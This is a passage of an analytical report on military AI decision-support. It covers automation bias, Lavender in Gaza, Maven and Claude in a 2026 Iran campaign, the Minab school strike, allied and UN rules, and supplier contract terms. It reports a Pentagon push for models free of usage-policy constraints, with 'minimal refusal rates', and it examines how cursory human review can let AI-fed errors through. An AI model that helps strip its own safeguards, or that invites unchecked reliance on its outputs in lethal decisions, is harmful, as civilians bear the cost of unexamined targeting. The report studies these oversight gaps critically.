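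Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common problem. That figure is harder to interpret. The cadets' trial count, 516, almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change.

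The cadets' result is encouraging, and it is the first experimental evidence of its kind from a military group. But the cadets were students who took a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, and the study cannot show that training caused the difference. It counted only errors in which people followed bad advice and could not measure omissions, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The main comparison also used only rounds in which participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft, but an officer approving a strike on a building based on a database entry often has no comparable way to check.

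More reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system be right 500 times has little reason to examine its next recommendation closely.

### Gaza and the dispute over twenty seconds

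The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, software the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to search databases of suspected fighters in Gaza and generate recommendations. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the IDF relied heavily on AI-derived target lists. Officers reportedly approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds.

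The IDF acknowledged Lavender but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, designed "to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It said the magazine's figures were baseless. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

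The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous testimony that the army denies and later reporting disputes. The Cove argues that the exact figure matters less than whether an army has a defined procedure for exercising human authority over so many recommendations. That is partly right, but the figure still matters because 200 seconds would allow checks that are impossible in 20.

If Kahn and colleagues are correct about the confidence levels, people made much of the decision before any individual name came up. A commander who accepts recommendations above a certain score has decided, in general terms, how many mistakes to tolerate. The officer who later approves a name applies that choice. Humans still have authority over force, but the person who set the threshold is responsible for most of the decision.

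### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States used Maven extensively in the air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting that Kahn and colleagues cite. Claude was part of the system, even though Trump had ordered agencies the day before to stop using Anthropic's technology.

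Accounts of what Claude did are less consistent. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. The Air Force Times article attributes hundreds of strike coordinates to the software as a whole. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and Defense One (2026) cautioned against treating Maven as a Claude-based system, since Claude is one part of a much older project. These accounts could be partly consistent if other parts of Maven produce the candidates and Claude searches, summarises and ranks them. A ranking still affects which targets a commander sees first. How many targets Claude ranked and how long people spent on each remain unknown.

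### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts are as high as 182.

The school stood beside an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it. According to the New York Times, a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

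*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon under Hegseth had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

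The investigators also cited overreliance on AI. With Maven's help, staff built and checked target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This is an error of omission, a kind of error the West Point experiment could not measure.

Erfan's headline claims more than those findings support. Overreliance on AI was one factor among several, and the wrong entry was years old. Earlier reporting had pointed away from AI. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its sources. The two accounts are compatible, because Maven could have shortened the time available to find the error without having helped create it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural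 Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this argument, saying that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations faster and with fewer chances to verify it.

More time alone might not have prevented the strike on the Minab school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Crootof (2026) describes two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan that did not rely on such a system. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a criticism that applies whether a person or a program retrieved the intelligence.

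Nobody has publicly established whether Claude handled the Minab target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes, citing the New York Times, that the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions for this attack. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude was involved, but that such use would not have breached the company's limits. That follows from the wording of Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons, since people approved the strike. A model can therefore contribute to a decision that nobody properly examined without breaching its supplier's restriction.

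Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The company later gave Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

The full findings might settle some of this. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years. In July, members of Congress demanded that the findings be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation.

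### Can the software improve judgment?

Defenders of these systems point out that people reviewing targets without AI also get tired, miss documents and make mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. On that account, everyone on board would have been saved if the crew had relied more on the system.

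Software can also do routine work and leave people more time to think. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq invasion. In the Minab case, a program that compared the two databases could have found the analyst's note in seconds, and The Decoder's account presents better automated cross-checking as the remedy. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir now promotes its targeting software partly as a way to protect civilians.

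The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on speed. The Air Force Times article cites 2024 figures of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts, but the software has changed since, so those figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but the claim that AI targeting protects civilians still has to be demonstrated.

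Whether saved time improves judgment depends on whether commanders use it to give each target more attention, attack more targets or employ fewer reviewers. In the Iran campaign, the military struck targets very quickly while its civilian-protection staff was a fraction of its former size, so little of the saved time seems to have gone into review.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, urged caution about battlefield AI at a conference in Tampa in May 2026, calling for a "reality check". Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports his view that very few battlefield systems, if any, use "true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon or device itself. Bradley said the person who decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, because machines "can't be held accountable". He also promised that there would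 "always be a human in the loop".

Bradley does not oppose the technology. A month earlier, the admiral had told lawmakers that AI and autonomy were "critical" to watching the battlefield and projecting violence, according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that in Tampa, Bradley could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided people were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended.

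Bradley compared AI with the first sling, whose user needed confidence that the stone would hit the intended target. The comparison suits a guided missile better than Maven, because Maven suggests whom to hit and a sling doesn't. At Minab the missiles apparently hit the coordinates they were given, and the error was in what people believed about the place.

### What makes a review real

Review time is the easiest condition to set in advance. A headquarters can limit how many proposals each reviewer receives in a shift, or hold back targets until someone has examined them. Urgency justifies a short review for a missile launcher that is about to fire, but it is a poor reason to rush the review of a fixed compound that has been in a database for years, because the pace there comes from the commander's own plan.

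Reviewers also need information that did not come from the recommendation. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". It also proposes that operators state where the data came from and mark targets when the data is doubtful or the model was recently updated. For Minab, a date-stamped satellite image beside the database entry would probably have been more useful than a confidence score, because a score may express how well an object matches the file without showing that the file is about nine years out of date. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make users verify an output themselves, and warn that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

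Training should teach people when a particular system fails, since general suspicion would lead them to reject good warnings too. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Switching more often is reasonable if the description is true, but it becomes dangerous if officers assume that a system tested on tanks is also reliable for buildings. Staff also need to know which checks the software does not perform. Those who expected Maven to notice old intelligence apparently did not know that it doesn't check for this.

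The last condition is freedom to say no. The Cove suggests a second reviewer for strikes with a high risk to civilians, and reminds the soldiers who read it, "You can say no." That freedom means little if refusing harms an officer's career or a superior sends the target to someone else. Refusal rates are an imperfect guide, because a low rate may mean that the proposals were good. It would be more informative to plant known errors among the proposals in an exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many the reviewers reject.

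## What other governments and international agreements require

Britain has adopted a stronger phrase than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", NATO uses nearly the same one, and Australia has not yet settled on an operational standard. All three set duties for governments and their staff, and those duties apply to suppliers only through contracts, if at all.

### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence sets the British standard in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 calls for "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording comes from the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

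Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons use the first half of the formula, but the second half weakens it. *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, a response by the British campaign group Article 36, objects that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything and leaves the military to decide what is appropriate. Drone Wars UK, another campaign group, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's position was "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

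That criticism of the phrase is fair, but it applies less to the procedures behind it. For every agreed use of a system, staff must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and review this if the use changes. They must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and software, to make sure humans stay in control of the effects. Each use gets an ethical risk rating. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

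JSP 936 also covers more software than the US directive, whose application to the Maven Smart System is unclear. It expressly includes programs that recognise objects in surveillance footage and tools that help staff develop courses of action, whether or not they count as weapons. It should therefore apply to the Digital Targeting Web, a planned British network that RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces.

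However, the checks that would most help a reviewer short of time are optional. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. Staff *should* identify other sources of information when software advises an operator, and an expert *should* check outputs that support risky decisions. A British officer who approved a strike based on one old database entry might breach the law of war, but would not necessarily breach either provision.

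JSP 936 binds everyone in the ministry, including the people who use the systems, but it is a departmental policy that the ministry reviews at least every two years and can rewrite. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

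Britain also has unusually detailed published rules on buying military AI. Ministry teams must make suppliers show that they are competent to deliver the product, and must require convincing arguments for trusting any third-party software in it. Someone must also document where all the training and test data came from, which would be very hard for a large language model trained on much of the internet. The law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers that the ministry, in its later guidance, expects them to consider responsible use during development and to document it.

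These rules mostly concern whether the product is good enough. JSP 936 is less strict about ensuring that the ministry can keep using it. Contracts "should consider" support throughout the product's life, including access to data, algorithms and models. The chapter on suppliers does not forbid a company to restrict or withdraw its model.

### NATO, Australia and India

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. As The Cove quotes them, they require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". This is close to the American wording and just as open to interpretation. The principles are a political commitment among allies. No court or inspector enforces them, and each member applies them through its own rules. They place no direct duty on companies. A NATO review board has been developing a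 certification standard for responsible AI, which would affect suppliers if allied buyers required certification.

Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. Treaty law supports the first requirement, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges Australia to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty falls on the state, so a supplier is involved only as far as reviewers need and can obtain its information.

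The Cove criticizes Australia for publishing principles without an operational standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation and has 90 seconds to act. It argues that, in practice, Australians working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. An Australian officer may therefore answer to Australian law while using a procedure that Americans designed. The Cove proposes, among other remedies, a rule for when a decision-support system needs a new legal review because its supplier has updated, retrained or replaced the model. Without such a rule, commanders could rely on a version that lawyers have not approved.

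In October 2024, India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI. It gives developers and military evaluators criteria for reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework addresses suppliers more directly than NATO's principles do, but it consists of guidelines and deals more with the quality of the system than with who decides whether to use force.

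### China's position and its understandings with the United States

China says that weapons should remain under human control, but it defines the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, almost none would qualify. For example, a drone that hunts a particular model of truck for an hour would not qualify if its operators could stop it.

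The paper is a diplomatic position and binds neither China's armed forces nor its companies. China does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that outsiders could use to judge its conduct. Chinese academics discuss the problem in detail, at least as it arises in America. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for technical standards specifying which uses need logs and independent audits, and which contractors must cooperate with investigations. It is a university centre's analysis of US policy, not a statement of Chinese policy.

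The clearest understanding between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. China's account included the same point. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it does not rule out software that detects an incoming attack or proposes targets. It is not a treaty, and it set up no inspections.

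The Shenzhen talks of November 2026 produced something broader but much less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

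Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, but neither government has defined the word. A missile attack on a capital is surely major, while a drone strike on one truck probably isn't, even though a swarm could make hundreds of such strikes in a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also describes the agreement as covering "major" decisions and points out that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "involved" is also vague, since even a cursory approval would count.

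The two governments said nothing about verification, which would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target. Each country would need access to the other's software, logs or command posts to check that. For now, each government can cite the Shenzhen understanding against the other, but it gives commanders and suppliers no instructions.

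### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Most efforts to write binding international rules have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement to the convention's expert group. They advocated "meaningful human control" and said they were ready to start negotiations based on the group's draft text. Australia did not join them. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive and aligned with those of the United States and Britain.

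Support had grown by the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. They wanted states to negotiate the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

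The talks failed shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21, after an all-night session. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Jurist names both the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. The Guardian and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blame Russia. Both governments opposed a binding mandate, so these accounts may differ only over whose objection ended the last session.

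The conference instead told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ambassador is partly right, because the group now has to produce a text, but any state that dislikes it in 2028 can still block it or insist that it be voluntary.

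Armies are already using these weapons while the talks continue. In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon acting without human involvement (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*).

Even a binding protocol might not apply to much of military AI, because the UN's working description of an autonomous weapon excludes Maven and other decision-support systems. A protocol would also bind states, and would affect companies only through national law or contract terms.

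Other diplomatic efforts are broader but voluntary. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's answer, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and cooperation within NATO. None of these creates a rule that a court could enforce against an army or its supplier.

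### When the supplier is foreign

An American commander who loses access to an American model can at least appeal to a government with power over the company. A British or German commander using the same model may have no such government to appeal to, and either the company or the US government could interrupt access.

Suppose a British headquarters uses an American company's AI model to plan an operation that the US government opposes. The company may be willing to keep serving the headquarters, and may even have promised in writing never to interrupt the service. If the US government then forbids the export of the model or its updates, the company has to obey. The British government might recover some money under the contract, but that would not immediately give the headquarters a working model.

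An ally can also lose access to a model because of a dispute it has no part in. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, a foreign force using Claude through an American integrator would have had reason to ask whether the integrator would keep the model for its other customers. Buyers have further reason to worry about losing access because of past interruptions to Starlink in Ukraine and to Microsoft's services for an Israeli military unit.

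JSP 936 addresses part of the problem. Before Britain uses AI developed abroad, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets the ethical standards in British policy. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that staff assess whether another government's export controls would limit the ministry's freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate" the system.

British politicians have begun to worry about this more openly. Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster and some policymakers' fear of growing dependence on an untrustworthy ally. The government has so far pursued both independence and closer ties. On August 24, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its own military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. On September 22 he announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, with one aim being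 to help the two countries' forces work together more easily. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop such technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. Cole and Wilkinson expect the reliance on America to continue, and call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Those measures would help expose flaws in a model but would do little to help if a sound model stopped working.

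Governments in continental Europe have tried several ways to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers. In May 2025, Germany's military IT company chose a version of Google's cloud that runs in the company's own data centres, cut off from Google's network. This makes a sudden shutdown from outside much harder, though the company still depends on Google for new versions. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

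The European Union has gone furthest in making this concern a legal condition. In May 2025 it created SAFE, a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for buying defence equipment. For the more complex categories, which include AI, the contractor must be able to change the product's design without restrictions from countries outside the programme, and must have the legal authority to replace or remove components subject to such restrictions. A contractor that built its system around an American model might have to show that it could remove the model. The condition applies only to purchases made with the loans, and the authority to replace a component is of limited use if no other model performs as well.

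A government that buys from a domestic company still depends on that company's cooperation. Mistral could refuse a French military use or withdraw a model, just as an American company could, but Mistral is subject to French law.

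## Contract terms on what the military may use AI for

Almost all of the rules on human judgment bind governments, so a company that wants a say in how an army uses its model has to get it by contract. The company can seek use restrictions, which can prohibit even legal uses. Hegseth instead wanted an any-lawful-use clause, which permits any legal use.

### Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026

The Pentagon adopted the any-lawful-use clause in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that the Department of War (2026) issued in Hegseth's name. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

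A supplier could satisfy the first of these instructions and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests because of its training. Tillipman therefore reads the demand for unconstrained models as covering technical guardrails and refusals as well as contract terms. "Usage policy" more naturally means a document, but some evidence supports her reading. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a rejected draft.

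Hegseth justified the policy by describing military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. On that view, negotiating a supplier's restrictions slows the military down against its rivals.

The word "lawful" also sets a lower standard than it may seem. The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 and its AI Ethical Principles because both are only policies. If it did, a use that the old policy prohibited could still be lawful, and a supplier that had signed a bare any-lawful-use clause would have no grounds to object.

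The standard clause does not appear to be public. LexBlog noted after the memo that the department had not released the clause. In October the department issued templates for a related demand, that AI models be truthful and free of ideological bias. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates include sample contract wording, which each part of the department can adapt to its own purchases.

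### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, drafted a similar rule for civilian agencies in March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. A supplier would presumably have had to remove a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals that the model had learned in training.

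The draft still allowed a use restriction if the agency agreed to it, because its last paragraph let an agency and a supplier revise the licence together when placing an order.

GSA changed its approach in June after industry objected. The revised clause would let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only with its commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A supplier selling a tool to summarise benefit claims would not need to ban surveillance, because the contract would not cover it.

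GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June and does not mention a return of the broad licence. But the issued clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on a usage policy on its website for a restriction it cares about.

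### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic was willing to accept all lawful uses except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. It could therefore argue that it was keeping existing terms, and the department could answer that its policy had changed and every supplier now had to accept the new one.

The company's reasons for the two bans differ. In a public statement in February, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department on research to improve them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's leaders similarly worried that the military might use the models where the technology is unreliable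 or could endanger lives. Because this argument depends on the current state of the technology, better models would weaken it.

Better models would worsen the surveillance problem that worried Amodei. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, for a very large number of people. Amodei thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

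The department told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the company's models for it. If that is right, an express ban would not have blocked anything the department planned to do. But the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. If the word covers only activities the law already forbids, it may not cover buying and analysing location records, the records Amodei had in mind. The government also objected in principle that an express ban would let a contractor decide which lawful uses were off limits, even if the department never wanted the banned use.

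### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal had been "rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also quotes the contract, whose wording is weaker than the red lines.

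The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". This permission is about as broad as the one Hegseth had demanded. Operational requirements can hardly restrain the military, since it sets them itself. The protocols might, but the quoted text does not specify whose protocols count. OpenAI could argue that its own safety procedures qualify, and the department could argue that only established government procedures do.

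The department may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is better than a clause that only requires uses to be lawful, because it also covers policy, but how much it prohibits depends on how much control the policy requires. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved drone may find and attack a particular model of truck without anyone approving each strike. If no rule requires human control over those strikes, the sentence would not stop the department from having OpenAI's model direct the drone, whereas Anthropic's ban would have. OpenAI is confident that this cannot happen, but largely because it supplies the model only through the cloud, behind a safety stack that it runs.

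The contract similarly keeps the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only those that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". It does not mention social credit or any other specific use. If the government decided that software could make a certain decision alone, the wording would no longer cover that decision, unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood when the parties signed it.

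OpenAI says the contract does fix them. It says the agreement refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. That would be a real restriction, especially since Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman finds limited support for this claim. The contract cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but whether that locks in the 2023 version depends on wording that OpenAI has not published.

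The excerpts raise two further doubts. First, the dated reference appears in a sentence on testing, while the sentence on directing weapons refers only to "Department policy", without a date. Second, the contract also cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which governs foreign-intelligence surveillance within the United States, but those years are part of the laws' usual names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and lawyers who cite them ordinarily mean the current versions.

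The original text's terms on intelligence work barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A department lawyer could argue that monitoring under any internal rule is constrained, or that records anyone can buy are not private. The text also barred use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that generally keeps the army out of policing, and by other applicable law.

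### The March amendment and the word "intentionally"

The agreement drew immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2, Altman announced new language on surveillance. Under this language, consistent with applicable laws, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The language also includes the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

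Naming purchased data is a substantial gain for OpenAI, because it addresses the gap in the law that worried Amodei. The phrase "the Department understands" may also help, because officials would find it hard to argue in a later dispute that they never thought the limit covered purchased records.

The opening words about applicable laws are less helpful because they could mean that the ban holds because the law requires it, or only as far as the law requires it. Tillipman leans towards the second, weaker reading, since the whole agreement defines its limits through legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

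The word "intentionally" raises a different problem. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign spy's contacts and the answer includes the names, homes and habits of forty Americans, the department can say that it intended to watch the spy and that the Americans' details were incidental. Tillipman warns that compliance could then depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model produces. She thinks the qualifier could negate the whole prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include results that officials could foresee, or sets procedures for handling them. The amendment as OpenAI published it does neither.

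Altman also announced that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services (The Intercept, 2026). This assurance is not in the contract language that OpenAI published, so it may not be a contract term. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman's phrase was "a follow-on modification". A modification would ordinarily be easier to arrange than a new agreement.

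### The agreements of May 1, 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle; Anthropic was not included.

Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether "lawful operational use" is narrower than "any lawful use", because the phrase comes from an announcement. The word "operational" might exclude activities that aren't military operations. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained in July that the department had given "virtually no details" of the terms and no meaningful information about safeguards against misuse.

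*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 heavily redacted pages, obtained through a lawsuit, about the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Under those agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". By September the government had released one contract reflecting OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but not the other companies' equivalents.

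Contracts with the same wording can still lead to different limits in practice. Before the February dispute, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, and had removed some restrictions from their models. Semafor reports that OpenAI also accepted the clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. A soldier might therefore get an answer from one product and a refusal from another, even though the contracts allow the same uses.

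Having eight suppliers also weakens any one company's restrictions. Altman told employees that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." The eight include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds can host other developers' models. If the military gets a model through one of them, the developer's restrictions may depend on a separate commercial agreement that the Pentagon never signed.

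### One search under three contracts

A hypothetical request shows how the different wordings would apply. A military security office buys a month of phone location records for an American city with a naval base. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that was near the base for several nights and also at a certain foreign consulate, and to work out where each owner lives. The data covers 200,000 phones, nearly all owned by US residents with no connection to espionage.

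The law on such a search is unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long run of location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it bought. In this hypothetical case, the office's lawyers agree with the agency.

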